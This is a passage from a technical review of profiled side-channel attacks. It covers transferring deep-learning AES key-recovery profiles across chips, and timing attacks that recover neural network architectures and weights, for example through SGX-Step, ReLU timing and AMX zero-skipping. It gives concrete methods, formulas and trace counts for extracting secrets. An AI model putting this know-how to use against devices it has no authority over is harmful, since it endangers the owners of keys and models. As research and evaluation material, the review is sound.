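Ninan and colleagues fine-tuned the XMEGA network on 10,000 labelled target traces and again counted only the traces used for scoring. Together, these two errors produced the study's most impressive results. The attack recovered the key byte at all nine positions, with between 11 and 2,541 traces. On-the-fly fine-tuning, the version a real attacker could use, worked at seven positions and needed between 100 and 5,000 traces.

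Ninan and colleagues name two papers that make both errors, and call the conclusions of both over-optimistic. *Train or Adapt a Deeply Learned Profile?* (Genevey-Metat, Heuser and Gérard, 2021) starts from networks trained on other probe positions, measurement channels or chips. The other paper is *Cross-Device Profiled Side-Channel Attacks using Meta-Transfer Learning* (Yu, Shan and colleagues, 2021).

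That criticism is right for an attacker who has never known the target's key. It matters less for an evaluator, who may know the key and want only to save time. Genevey-Metat and colleagues address both groups, and report better accuracy or faster training for a fixed amount of data from the target device. Their results are useful evidence that networks can reuse what they learned on another device, but they do not show how many traces an attacker would need.

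### Does the distance between mean traces predict failure?

An attacker would like to know in advance whether a profile will work. Ninan and colleagues tested a simple measure, the Euclidean distance between the mean trace of the profiling chip, μₚ, and that of the target, μₜ:

d = √( Σⱼ (μₚ[j] − μₜ[j])² )

The attacker can calculate this distance without labels. On the STM32F3, positions with a larger distance tended to need more traces or to fail, though the relationship was loose and not linear. It also held for the traces with delay, and Grootjen's comparison of 15 boards suggested the same trend.

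The distance between mean traces can mislead in both directions. If each of 1,000 samples is 10 units higher on the target, the distance is 316, yet subtracting the offset removes the problem completely. Normalisation makes the two mean traces identical, so the distance falls to zero at every position, but the attack still failed at four of the nine positions on the STM32F3. The attack depends on how the trace changes with the secret, which can differ even when the mean traces match.

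The chip's layout is a likely physical reason. Ninan and colleagues attribute most of the variation between positions to the probe's distance from the data bus and the arithmetic unit, whose locations differ between the two types of chip.

### Profiling at many probe positions

Another approach is to train the profile to tolerate a misplaced probe, so that it needs no adaptation traces. In *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, teams in Munich and Zurich trained a single network on traces from many probe positions over one chip, then tested it on another chip in the other team's laboratory. The chips were STM32F3s running unprotected AES software. The teams bought their equipment separately and did not visit each other, and the Zurich team placed its probe by eye from a photograph.

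Each team recorded traces on an 11-by-11 grid with steps of half a millimetre, at two heights a quarter of a millimetre apart. To choose the training data, they trained a separate network at each point and calculated its mean rank, the average position of the correct value when the network ranks all 256 possible values from one trace. Random guessing gives 127.5. They kept the points with a mean rank of 120 or lower, about 20% of those at the lower height and 12% at the upper one, and trained the final network on the traces from all these points together.

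The network detected leakage on the other laboratory's chip over an area of the grid, though less strongly than on its own chip. It also worked between the grid points and when the height changed.

Training on many positions also uses more data, which might have explained the benefit. To test this, the researchers recorded 7.9 million training traces at the single best point, about five times as many as the network for many positions had used from the lower height, and trained on them for much longer. On the same chip, this network was more accurate at that point and worse everywhere else. On the other laboratory's chip, it found significant leakage at only one grid point. Variety in the profiling data therefore mattered more than quantity, as it did when Bhasin and colleagues and Golder and colleagues profiled on several boards. Here the variety came from moving the probe over one chip,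 which is cheaper than obtaining more chips.

They also reused the dataset of Ninan and colleagues with the roles of the chips reversed, training on the chip measured at nine positions and testing on the one measured only at its centre. With the number of training traces held at 135,000, using all nine positions instead of the best single one improved the mean rank from 68 to 30 on the XMEGA and from 91 to 73 on the STM32F3. The gains were not steady, and with six or seven positions the STM32F3 network did no better than chance. Because all the test traces came from the centre, this experiment provides little evidence about tolerance to a misplaced probe.

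A harder test used the AES circuit built into another chip, the STM32F415. Its leakage was so weak that training a classifier was unstable. The researchers instead trained a network to estimate 16 Hamming distances from each trace, one for each byte, and ran correlation power analysis on the estimates. This can help with transfer because correlation ignores offset and scale. If a new chip raises all the estimates by the same amount or doubles their spread, the ranking of the key guesses does not change.

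They trained the hybrid on one chip and attacked another in a different room. The two set-ups shared only the probe. The hybrid recovered the full 16-byte key after 659,000 target traces at one probe position and 669,000 at another, with none used for adaptation. An earlier attempt with 128,000 traces per position did not recover the full key at any position.

No study has yet compared this approach directly with adaptation. The software AES results are mean ranks, which do not convert simply into the number of traces an attack needs. The researchers scaled each laboratory's traces only as a whole, to values between −1 and 1, and did not match the mean and variance at each point in time. Adding that step would be an obvious next test, since Ninan and colleagues needed as few as ten target traces for it. The approach also assumes that the profiling and target chips are the same model, and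 even a small difference between them may matter. One of the two laboratories had unknowingly started with a different version of the STM32F3, and the researchers confirmed that the two versions differ.

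## Can a profile carry over to a different type of chip?

A profile can sometimes carry over to a chip with a different design, but the more reliable methods still need a copy of the target. To attack a chip without having a copy of it, He and colleagues trained their network, PD-Net, on several other types of chip. PD-Net succeeded in 29 of 70 settings, while the best earlier method succeeded in four.

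### What changes and what stays the same

Word width is the number of bits that a chip processes at once. An 8-bit microcontroller handles the 16 bytes of AES one at a time, a 32-bit chip can move four together, and a hardware circuit may process all 128 bits in one clock cycle. When an attack targets one byte, the other bits processed with it act as noise. If the bits are random and contribute equally to the power, the Hamming weight of n bits has a variance of n/4, so the target byte contributes 2, the other 24 bits on a 32-bit chip contribute 6, and the other 120 bits in a 128-bit circuit contribute 30. Even with perfect measurements, the signal-to-noise ratio would be at most 1/3 on the 32-bit chip and 1/15 in the circuit. The loss is smaller when a 32-bit chip looks up S-box values one at a time, as AES software often does.

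Timing also changes, because the same step of AES takes a different number of clock cycles on each processor. The number of samples per cycle depends on the chip's clock speed and the oscilloscope's sampling rate. *It's a Kind of Magic* (Karayalçın, Krček and colleagues, 2025) uses public traces that illustrate the range. The ASCAD chip runs at 4 MHz, and its traces have 2 billion samples per second, or 500 per cycle. The ESHARD traces come from a 32-bit chip running at 30 MHz and have 200 million samples per second, or fewer than seven per cycle. A step lasting 20 cycles would fill 10,000 samples in ASCAD and about 133 in ESHARD. The attacker has to crop or resample the traces before a network with a fixed input size can accept both kinds.

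Differences in memory can matter even when the processor is the same. In *Inter-Architecture Portability of Artificial Neural Networks and Side Channel Attacks*, Gopale, Ditzler and colleagues (2022) simulated 12 systems with the same 32-bit ARM core but different caches and main memory. Multilayer perceptrons trained on one system identified a key byte from a single trace more than 99.9% of the time on that system, but less than 12.1% of the time on a test set that pooled all 12. One-twelfth of that set came from the training system, so accuracy on the other 11 averaged about 4%, still above the 0.4% expected by chance.

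Chips can also differ in what they leak. Some leak the Hamming weight of a value, and others leak its Hamming distance from the value it replaces. If a chip sets its data lines to all ones before each byte, the distance is 8 minus the weight, so power falls as the weight rises. A profile from a chip where power rises with weight would then be consistently wrong, as in the upside-down probe example.

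Every AES-128 implementation uses the same S-box and produces the same first-round S-box outputs from the same key and plaintext, so the formula for the label and the method of scoring key guesses need no change on a different type of chip. The attacker still has to carry over the link between traces and labels.

### What each approach needs

Three approaches differ in how much they require from a copy of the target:

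| Approach | Traces from other types of chip | Traces from a copy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Labelled | Labelled, but fewer than usual |
| Conditional GAN | Labelled, with the masks known | Labelled, with the masks unknown |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled, from several types | None |

In principle, none of them needs traces from the target itself until the attack begins.

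### Transfer learning saves measurements

In *TranSCA*, Thapar, Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020) train a base network once, on labelled traces from any device. They then fine-tune it on far fewer labelled traces from a "dummy device" similar to the target, and use the fine-tuned network in the attack. According to *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024), training from scratch took 100,000 traces in one case, and fine-tuning took less than a third as many.

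According to the review, the fine-tuning traces come from the victim's own device during known operations. Labelling them could require the victim's key, which is the error that Ninan and colleagues criticised. Using a dummy device avoids this problem, but an attacker who has one could also profile it from scratch. TranSCA therefore saves measurements and training time, but the attacker still needs a copy of the device. Thapar and colleagues validated it on simulated power traces for different FPGA families, which are weaker evidence than measurements of real chips.

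*Cross-Device Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks using Filter and Autoencoder* describes two other methods that worked across different types of chip. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues sorted pairs of devices into four classes, and their method, FL-PA, reportedly worked even between heterogeneous devices. Yu and colleagues combined transfer learning with meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. They attacked different processors using both power and electromagnetic emission, but fine-tuned their network on labelled traces from the target.

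### Learning where to look from a reference chip

The conditional GAN framework of Karayalçın and colleagues deals with masked AES. A masked chip handles a random mask and the S-box output XORed with that mask, instead of the S-box output itself, and the two values leak at different points in the trace. Neither reveals the key alone, so a network has to find both and combine them. An attacker who knew the masks could find those points easily, but secure products usually keep masks in protected registers that even someone with a copy of the product cannot read.

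The attacker therefore runs a similar masked AES on a reference chip of another type, where they control everything and know the masks. For each sample in the trace, they calculate the signal-to-noise ratio for each of the two values:

SNR = Var(E[X|Y]) / E[Var(X|Y)]

X is the measurement at that sample, and Y is the mask or the masked output. The numerator is how much the average measurement varies across values of Y, and the denominator is the noise that remains when Y is fixed. The samples with the highest ratios become the reference features, up to 100 of them in these experiments.

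Two networks then train against each other:

1. The generator takes a full trace from a copy of the target and outputs as many features as there are reference features.
2. The discriminator receives a set of features together with the matching S-box output, and estimates whether the features came from the reference chip or the generator.
3. The generator learns to produce features that the discriminator mistakes for reference features.

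A conditional GAN receives extra information, such as labels. Here only the discriminator receives the labels, which it uses to check that the generator's features fit the S-box output. The generator therefore has to extract real leakage. Without the labels, it could succeed with features that had a realistic distribution but no connection to the secret. Because the generator needs no labels, it also works on target traces. The attacker trains an ordinary attack network on the features the generator extracts from the copy's traces, then applies both networks to the target.

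Karayalçın and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary network that used no reference chip. The table shows how many of the 16 key bytes each attack recovered and, in brackets, how many traces it needed to recover them. Each attack had up to 2,000 target traces and used none for adaptation. The ASCAD and DPA contest traces come from 8-bit AVR chips, and the other two sets from 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4 chips.

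| Target | No reference | ASCAD as reference | DPA contest as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA contest, 8-bit | 3 (140–1,454) | 16 (1–7) | Not applicable |
| CHES contest, 32-bit | 14 (77–1,369) | 16 (18–51) | 16 (36–858) |
| ESHARD, 32-bit | 15 (462–1,957) | 16 (206–1,105) | 5 (1,051–1,787) |

Knowledge from an 8-bit chip can clearly help attack a 32-bit one. It also makes a working attack network easier to find. On the DPA contest traces, 65% of randomly chosen network designs succeeded with ASCAD as the reference, compared with only 0.74% without a reference.

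However, the wrong reference can do harm, as the last row shows. Karayalçın and colleagues conclude that similar processors and bus widths matter more than the details of the masking, but both reference chips are 8-bit AVRs running at 4 MHz, so this doesn't explain the difference between them. The type of measurement doesn't explain it either, since ASCAD's electromagnetic traces were a better reference than the DPA contest's power traces even for the CHES target, which was also measured through power. The masking may be part of the reason, because the DPA contest chip uses only 16 possible mask values and ASCAD uses 256. The strength of the reference chip's leakage may also matter.

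This method still depends heavily on the copy of the target. With ASCAD as the reference and the DPA contest chip as the target, an attack built with 10,000 labelled traces from the target's dataset needed 627 traces, while one built with 70,000 needed nine. The experiments also leave out some of the difficulty of a real attack. For example, the ESHARD profiling and attack traces come from one recording of one chip with one fixed key. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Karayalçın and colleagues state that the framework does not specifically address portability. Any loss in performance caused by differences between the copy and the target would therefore add to the number of traces needed.

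Karayalçın and colleagues recommend a reference with the same word width as the target. They doubt that a software reference on an 8-bit chip would help against AES in hardware.

### Training on many types of chip

With domain generalisation, the attacker does not need a copy of the target chip. The attacker trains on labelled traces from several other types of chip and hopes that what these have in common also holds for the target.

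Training on one type of chip is unlikely to be enough to recover a key from another type. Kivilcim (2025), in *Heterogenous Gross Device Deep Learning Power Analysis Attack*, trained two networks on power traces from a Piñata board and attacked an FPGA and a similar STM32F microcontroller with countermeasures. Neither network recovered the key from either device, though both reduced the number of keys left to search.

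Gopale and colleagues obtained much better results by training on several of their simulated systems while keeping the total number of traces fixed. Training on two systems raised accuracy on the pooled test set to between 37% and 46% in one example, depending on the type of network. Training on six raised it to between 98% and 99.9%. Half of the test traces in the six-system case came from systems in the training set, but even if the networks made no errors on those, they must have identified at least 96% of the key bytes on the other six systems. All 12 systems shared one processor core and differed only in memory, so transferring between them is much easier than moving from an 8-bit chip to a 32-bit one.

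He and colleagues trained PD-Net on more varied hardware. Its nine source domains, which differ in the chip or the type of measurement, include:

- **32-bit microcontrollers:** ARM Cortex-M0, M1, M3 and M4
- **8-bit microcontrollers:** three series of AVR ATmega
- **128-bit hardware:** a Xilinx Virtex-5 FPGA

Some of the traces record power and others electromagnetic emission.

PD-Net separates a trace's content, which is the information about the algorithm, from its style, which comes from the particular device. Sayadi and colleagues made a similar separation but used the style to generate synthetic boards. PD-Net is instead designed to learn features that do not depend on style, using two losses to align those features across devices. One loss, the MMD, compares the overall distributions of features.

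The other is a prototypical loss, which works with individual labels. In its usual form, the prototype c_y is the average of the features g(x) over traces with label y. The network gives a trace a higher probability for a label the closer its features are to that label's prototype:

P(y|x) = exp(−‖g(x) − c_y‖²) / Σ_z exp(−‖g(x) − c_z‖²)

The sum runs over all labels z, and the loss is −log P for the correct label. Suppose two labels have prototypes at 1 and 3, and a trace has a feature of 1.5. The squared distances are 0.25 and 2.25, so the first label gets a probability of 88%. If that label is correct, training moves the feature closer to 1.

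If all the source chips share the same prototypes, this loss gives each label similar features on all of them. That would prevent the swapped labels that the MMD alone can miss. The loss doesn't guarantee this for an unseen chip, whose traces might still be mapped near the wrong prototypes.

He and colleagues tested PD-Net without any adaptation to the target:

| Method | Successes | Divergences | Neither |
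|---|---|---|---|
| PD-Net | 29 (41%) | 10 (14%) | 31 (44%) |
| Best earlier method | 4 (6%) | 19 (27%) | 47 (67%) |

The paper's abstract gives these counts without defining the terms. In this field, success usually means that the correct key ranks first within the available traces, and divergence presumably means that its rank worsens as the attack uses more traces. The abstract describes transfer between 8-bit and 32-bit devices as robust but makes no such claim for the FPGA. Many of the failures may therefore involve the FPGA, which would fit its greater word width and different kind of leakage.

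Randomness in training could also affect the counts. Sayadi and colleagues trained a network three times on the same two boards, changing only the random seed, and attacked the Piñata. The final guessing entropies were 0.98 (a near-success), 25.5 (a partial result) and 235 (a ranking much worse than chance).

### What a 41% success rate means

A method that works in 41% of settings is useful to an attacker who cannot obtain a copy of the target. Trying it takes little extra effort once the attacker has recorded the traces, and even a partial result may leave few enough possible keys to try them all.

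But 41% is not the probability of success against any particular device, because the 70 settings are not a random sample of the chips in use. An attacker should expect better odds when the target resembles one of the source chips. The rate also doesn't show how many traces the successful attacks needed. Like any profiled attack, domain generalisation is worth using only where it beats correlation power analysis.

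For an evaluator, the result undermines the assumption that a product is safe from profiled attacks because nobody else can buy or program a copy. But a failed transfer is poor evidence of security, since other source chips or another training run might succeed. The evaluator can usually profile the product itself, which is a more demanding test.

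## How does inference time reveal a network's architecture?

Inference time depends on a network's architecture, but many architectures take the same total time, so an attacker who knows only the total needs a list of candidates to choose from. Finer timing reveals more. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues timed individual processor instructions and recovered more than 93% of the details of an average network, but their attacker had to control the victim's operating system.

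### Adding up the layers

To run a layer, a chip has to do arithmetic and move data, mainly the layer's weights, inputs and outputs. It can usually do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Starting a layer also has a fixed cost, however small the layer is. The total latency is roughly

T = Σₗ [ max(Fₗ / C, Bₗ / W) + h ]

Here Fₗ is the number of multiplications in layer l, C is how many the chip can do per second, Bₗ is the number of bytes to move, W is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and h is the fixed overhead. The part inside the maximum is called the roofline model. *KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to predict how long language models take to run on graphics processors (GPUs). It adds an efficiency factor because real programs rarely reach a chip's top speed.

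A convolutional layer slides small filters over a stack of grids called channels. A colour image has three channels, and each filter produces one new channel. Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, give the number of multiplications as

output width × output height × output channels × filter width × filter height × input channels

A network that processes a 32-by-32 colour image might start with two convolutional layers, each with 64 3-by-3 filters. The first layer has 3 input channels, so it needs 32 × 32 × 64 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,769,472 multiplications. The second has 64 input channels, so it needs 37,748,736, about 21 times as many.

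Suppose a chip does a billion multiplications per second, moves 100 million bytes per second and stores each number in one byte. The table also includes a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and leaves out the fixed overhead.

| Layer | Multiplications | Arithmetic | Data movement | Layer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.8 million | 1.8 ms | 0.7 ms | 1.8 ms |
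| Second convolution | 37.7 million | 37.7 ms | 1.7 ms | 37.7 ms |
| Fully connected | 4.1 million | 4.1 ms | 41.0 ms | 41.0 ms |

The fully connected layer takes longest even though it needs only a ninth as many multiplications as the second convolution. It uses each of its 4 million weights once, so memory limits its speed, while a convolution reuses the same few weights across the image. Language models can also be limited by memory. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) calculates that a linear layer does about M operations per byte when it processes M tokens (pieces of text), and so classifies generating one token at a time as memory-limited.

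The number of multiplications alone is therefore a poor predictor of latency. *BRP-NAS* (2020) compares operation counts and numbers of weights with latency for thousands of small networks on several devices, and finds no strong correlation for either. Adding up layer times works much better. In *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026), sums of predicted layer times came within 5.12% of the measured latency for all five networks tested on a microcontroller. Fixed overhead matters most for small networks. *Inference Latency Prediction at the Edge* (2022) reports that the overhead of TensorFlow Lite, a software library for running networks on phones and other small devices, was significant for some small networks.

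### Different networks with the same total

Two networks for the imaginary chip, A and B, both use 3-by-3 filters. Each halves the image's width and height once, with a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 square. Network A pools after its third convolution and network B after its second.

| Convolution | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32, 3 to 64 channels: 1.8 ms | 32×32, 3 to 64 channels: 1.8 ms |
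| 2 | 32×32, 64 to 64 channels: 37.7 ms | 32×32, 64 to 64 channels: 37.7 ms |
| 3 | 32×32, 64 to 64 channels: 37.7 ms | 16×16, 64 to 128 channels: 18.9 ms |
| 4 | 16×16, 64 to 128 channels: 18.9 ms | 16×16, 128 to 128 channels: 37.7 ms |
| Total | 96.1 ms | 96.1 ms |

The pooling layers do the same work in both networks, and so would any layers added at the end, because both networks produce an output of the same size. The fixed overhead is also equal. Network B has over 110,000 more weights, but moving them takes no extra time because arithmetic limits the speed of every convolution. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) likewise advises engineers that reducing memory traffic will not speed up an operation limited by arithmetic.

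Networks of different depth can also take almost the same time. Nine convolutions with 1-by-1 filters need as many multiplications as one with 3-by-3 filters, if the image size and number of channels stay the same. If each layer has a fixed overhead of 0.1 milliseconds, replacing the second convolution with nine such layers would add 0.8 milliseconds, or about 2% of the time that part of the network takes.

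On a GPU, layers that need different amounts of arithmetic can take the same time. A GPU divides an operation into blocks and shares them among its processing units in waves. Yao and colleagues give the example of nine blocks on four units, which take three waves and leave three units idle in the last. If every block takes equally long, a layer with 10, 11 or 12 blocks would also take three waves.

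NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of small image classifiers, illustrates how many architectures could have the same latency. *MAPLE* (2021) describes it as containing 15,625 architectures, built from a cell in which each connection performs one of five operations. The cell has six connections, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. If latency were exactly the sum of the operations' times, it would depend only on how many times each operation appears, not on where. Those counts can be chosen in 210 ways, so there would be at most 210 different latencies, each shared by an average of at least 74 architectures. On real chips, some of the architectures with the same counts would have different latencies, because an operation can take slightly longer in one position than in another.

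Total time still rules out many candidates. *HELP* (2021) lists the latencies of ten randomly chosen architectures from this benchmark on one GPU, and the slowest took 7.5 times as long as the fastest. If the attacker knows the target is one of ten networks with latencies that far apart, a single total may be enough to identify it. The attack by Won and colleagues on edge accelerators relies on such a list of candidates. Without one, the attacker can only estimate a general property of the network, such as its depth.

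### Estimating depth from total time

Duddu and colleagues assumed a weak attacker who can send inputs to a network, see its answers and time them. The attacker also knows what kind of data the network was trained on and has the same type of processor as the one running it. In the profiling phase, the researchers timed 100 networks of different depths and widths on an Intel Xeon server and trained a regression model to predict depth from latency. They argue that latency should depend mainly on depth, because a chip can do much of the work within a layer in parallel but has to run the layers in order. Wider layers also took longer in practice.

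The best regression model, a random forest, had a mean squared error of 3.77, which corresponds to a typical error of about two layers. Duddu and colleagues then tested it on three image classifiers in the style of VGG, a well-known family of convolutional networks:

| True depth, including pooling layers | Predicted depth | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 11 | 10.15 | 11 |
| 13 | 12.8 | 13 |

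All three answers are correct, but the second depends on rounding up, since rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10. Three networks are also too few to show that the errors are usually this small. The profiling data shows how depth and width can be confused, as one version of VGG16 took 0.60 seconds while a version of the deeper VGG19 took only 0.55.

Duddu and colleagues then used the estimated depth to search for a substitute network. A controller network proposed architectures of that depth, with 32, 64 or 128 filters per layer and filters 3 or 5 wide. They trained each proposed network to imitate the target's outputs and fed its accuracy back to the controller. The search returned the most accurate of the 50 architectures it explored.

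| Target depth | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 88.03% | 86.06% | 1.97 points |
| 11 | 89.26% | 85.65% | 3.61 points |
| 13 | 90.19% | 85.30% | 4.89 points |

The substitutes came within 5 percentage points of their targets' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. But the search could not have recovered the targets' architectures, because it replaced pooling layers with convolutions and did not allow layers with 256 filters, which two of the targets had. The first substitute had 535,114 weights, while its target had 309,290.

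Duddu and colleagues did not run the same search without the estimated depth, so it is also unclear how much the timing helped. Each convolution had six possible settings, which gives about 1.7 million substitutes with eight convolutions and 2.2 billion with twelve. An attacker who knew only that the network had at most twelve convolutions would face 2.6 billion possibilities. Learning that it had eight would rule out almost all of them, but only a sixth if it had twelve. Since trying 50 was enough to find a fairly accurate substitute, many architectures probably perform well on this task.

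Duddu and colleagues used a single type of processor and report no test on a second machine. They point out that the timing data must also match the size of the target's inputs. The same VGG network took 0.44 seconds on small greyscale images and 0.64 seconds on CIFAR-10. They timed the networks locally, so an attacker working over the internet would have to remove the connection delay from the measurements.

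### Timing individual operations

An attacker who can time each multiplication or activation function separately may learn the weights as well. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) did this on three kinds of microcontroller. They recorded power traces, recognised each operation by its shape in the trace, and measured how long it took. They assumed that the attacker already knew the number of layers and neurons from other side-channel methods.

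Much of the leakage came from ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. On these chips, it took a different number of clock cycles for positive and negative inputs. Its duration therefore revealed the sign of a neuron's weighted sum, which for a single active input x is

w x + b

where w is the weight and b the bias, a constant that the neuron adds. As x increases, the sum may change sign, and the value at which this happens depends on the ratio of b to w. If b is 108 and w is −3, the sum reaches zero when x is 36. One such value fits many pairs of weights and biases, but the values for several weights of the same neuron can narrow down the bias they share. Other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, leaked more than the sign.

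For networks that use floating-point numbers, Maji and colleagues also timed multiplications. On the ATmega328P, the 8-bit chip that Bhasin and colleagues used for AES, the duration depended on the numbers' significant digits. Maji and colleagues considered 128 digit patterns for a weight, each of which gave its own series of durations when multiplied by different inputs. They measured these series in advance and looked for the one that best matched the unknown weight's series.

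On a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, the attack recovered every floating-point weight and bias to within 1%, apart from an unknown scaling factor that did not change which digit the network chose. It recovered the weights exactly in versions of the network that used fixed-point numbers or only weights of 1 and −1.

The fixed-point attack transfers more easily than the floating-point one. The floating-point table is a profile of one type of chip, and Maji and colleagues had to measure a new one for each type. They calculated the fixed-point table, so that attack works on any chip where ReLU reveals the sign. They do not report making a table on one copy of a chip and using it on another. Transferring a table this way should be easier than transferring a power profile, because two copies of a simple microcontroller running the same code should take the same number of cycles,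 even if their power consumption differs.

The method is much harder to use on an accelerator, which performs many multiplications at once. Maji and colleagues expect that it would be very difficult to separate the individual operations. Activation functions on microcontrollers are still a concern, and *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* describes them as a particularly informative source of leakage.

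### Timing individual instructions

Park and colleagues attacked networks inside an enclave, a protected part of memory that even the computer's operating system cannot read. Intel's version is called SGX. An owner might use an enclave to run a valuable network on a cloud server without trusting the cloud provider. But the operating system can still interrupt the enclave, and an existing research tool, SGX-Step, does so after almost every instruction. The time between interruptions shows roughly how long each instruction took.

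The execution time of a single instruction reveals very little, because most instructions take only a few cycles and the measurements are noisy, but a long series of these times reveals much more. Each type of layer calls its own sequence of functions in the software library, and each function produces a typical pattern of instruction times. The size of a layer affects how often the loops in those functions repeat. For example, a loop that adds a bias to each output repeats once per output, so counting the repetitions gives the number of outputs.

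Park and colleagues recovered this information in two stages. They first used a neural network to identify which function each instruction belonged to, and inferred the layer types from the order of the functions. They then used a statistical model to divide each function into basic blocks (stretches of code without branches) and estimate how often each block ran. They trained the system on 300 randomly generated networks, averaging ten traces per network, and tested it on 100 new ones, averaging fifty traces per network. They repeated this for three software libraries.

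| | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of architecture details recovered | 97.3% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Lowest share for any network | 75.0% | 68.2% | 65.5% |
| Number of filters correct | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Max-pooling size correct | 71% | 58% | 72% |

The first row gives the average share of details that were right, such as layer types and filter sizes, not the share of networks recovered completely. The number of layers was always right. Pooling sizes were harder to recover. In Darknet, they affect only one function, while most other details affect several. Darknet also has two types of layer that run identical instructions, because neither changes the data during inference. Park and colleagues told these apart by looking at the neighbouring layers.

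The test networks followed the same rules as the training networks, which makes the task easier. Results were similar for LeNet and VGG-7, two well-known networks that did not follow those rules. The attack identified every layer type in both, but it got details wrong in two of LeNet's layers and misidentified one activation function in VGG-7.

The reconstructed architectures were accurate enough to help with another attack. Park and colleagues used them to make adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. These images fooled LeNet 57.8% of the time and VGG-7 83.4%. Images made with other architectures fooled them at most 34.0% and 46.3% of the time, respectively.

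Unlike an attack with a list of complete networks, this method can assemble a combination of layers that it has never seen. The list of possible layers and settings still has to cover the target, though, and the other assumptions are strong:

- **Control of the computer:** The attacker runs the operating system, can start inference repeatedly, and can interrupt the enclave at will.
- **Knowledge of the software:** The attacker knows the library and its version and has a copy of the program inside the enclave.
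- **Knowledge of the input:** The attacker knows the size of the images that the network accepts.
- **A quiet machine:** In the experiments, the network had a processor core to itself, and the processor ran at a fixed speed.

Park and colleagues describe only one computer for these measurements, a desktop with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor, and report no test that profiled one machine and attacked another. Their results therefore show that a profile works on new networks, but not whether it works on a new device. Some attackers would not need a profile that transfers between devices. For example, a dishonest cloud provider could profile on the same server that runs the victim's network.

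### When the weights affect the timing

Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, found that multiplication time depends on the numbers being multiplied in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplication unit in some server processors, contrary to what the latency formula assumes. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when none of the values in the varied input were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. They say the unit probably skips some of the work for zeros.

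Inference time reveals which of a network's weights are zero. Changing an input from zero to another value makes the multiplication take longer only if the matching weight is not zero. Dizani and colleagues attacked a network with a single layer and 64 hidden weights, using a program with no special privileges on the same server. They correctly identified 60% of the weights as zero or non-zero after 5 minutes and all of them after 50. The attack did not need the network's answers, but it did not reveal the values of the non-zero weights. Similar leakage exists on smaller devices. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) used timing to predict the classifications of embedded networks that take advantage of zeros.

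Dizani and colleagues' finding complicates attacks that recover an architecture, although they did not attempt one themselves. Developers often prune a network, setting many of its weights to zero to make it smaller. On AMX, a pruned network might run faster than an unpruned one with the same layers, so an attacker who profiled only unpruned candidates could mistake the pruned network for one with a smaller architecture. The effect may be weaker when a network keeps the AMX unit busy, because the timing difference was clearly measurable only when the unit had been idle between multiplications.

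## Does a timing profile from one accelerator identify the network on another?

A timing profile from one accelerator can identify the network on another if both accelerators are the same model and the network is on a short list of candidates. Won and colleagues timed nine image classifiers on one Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 and used those timings to identify the networks running on two other sticks. A single timing from either stick identified each network correctly 97% to 100% of the time. The profile worked without adaptation because the nine networks' latencies were far apart and varied little between sticks. A longer list of candidates or a device with less consistent timing would make the attack much weaker.

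### Nine networks on three sticks

The Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB device with an Intel chip, the Myriad X, for running vision networks. A host computer, often a small one such as a Raspberry Pi, loads the network onto the stick, sends it images and collects the outputs. In *Time to Leak*, the attacker owns one stick and can time an inference on someone else's.

The candidates were five ResNets and four VGGs, and the members of each family differ mainly in depth. Won and colleagues timed each network 100 times on the attacker's stick to build the profile. They then took one timing from a victim's stick and picked the candidate that fitted it best. They took no other timings from the victim's stick to adapt the profile, so the attack used only one target measurement. Random guessing would have been right 11% of the time.

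### From 100 timings to a probability

A mean and a variance describe a network's timings well only if they form a bell curve. Real latencies often don't, because other work on the machine occasionally delays a run. Won and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which builds the distribution from the timings themselves. It places a small curve over each profiling timing and averages the curves:

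p(t | c) = (1 / nh) Σᵢ K((t − tᵢ) / h)

Here t is the victim's timing, and t₁ to tₙ are the n profiling timings of candidate c. K is usually the standard bell curve, K(u) = exp(−u²/2) / √(2π). The bandwidth h sets the width of each small curve. If h is too small, the density drops almost to zero between profiling timings, and if it is too large, neighbouring candidates become hard to tell apart.

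When the attacker has several timings, the densities multiply:

p(t₁, …, tₘ | c) = p(t₁ | c) × … × p(tₘ | c)

As with AES, this assumes that the noise in each measurement is independent.

Suppose the attacker has four timings for each of two networks, with all latencies invented for this example. Network A took 30.0, 30.2, 30.4 and 31.0 milliseconds, and network B took 31.0, 31.2, 31.4 and 31.6. The value of h is 0.2. The victim's first timing is 30.9. It lies 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 milliseconds from A's timings, so the four values of exp(−u²/2) are 0.00004, 0.002, 0.044 and 0.882. Their sum is 0.929, and dividing by 4 × 0.2 × √(2π) gives a density of 0.463 for A.

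| Victim's timing | Density for A | Density for B |
|---|---|---|
| 30.9 ms | 0.463 | 0.625 |
| 30.3 ms | 1.043 | 0.0011 |
| Product | 0.483 | 0.0007 |

The first timing slightly favours B. It would do so much more strongly without A's one slow run, which accounts for almost all of A's density there. The second timing strongly favours A, and together the two timings make A about 700 times as likely as B.

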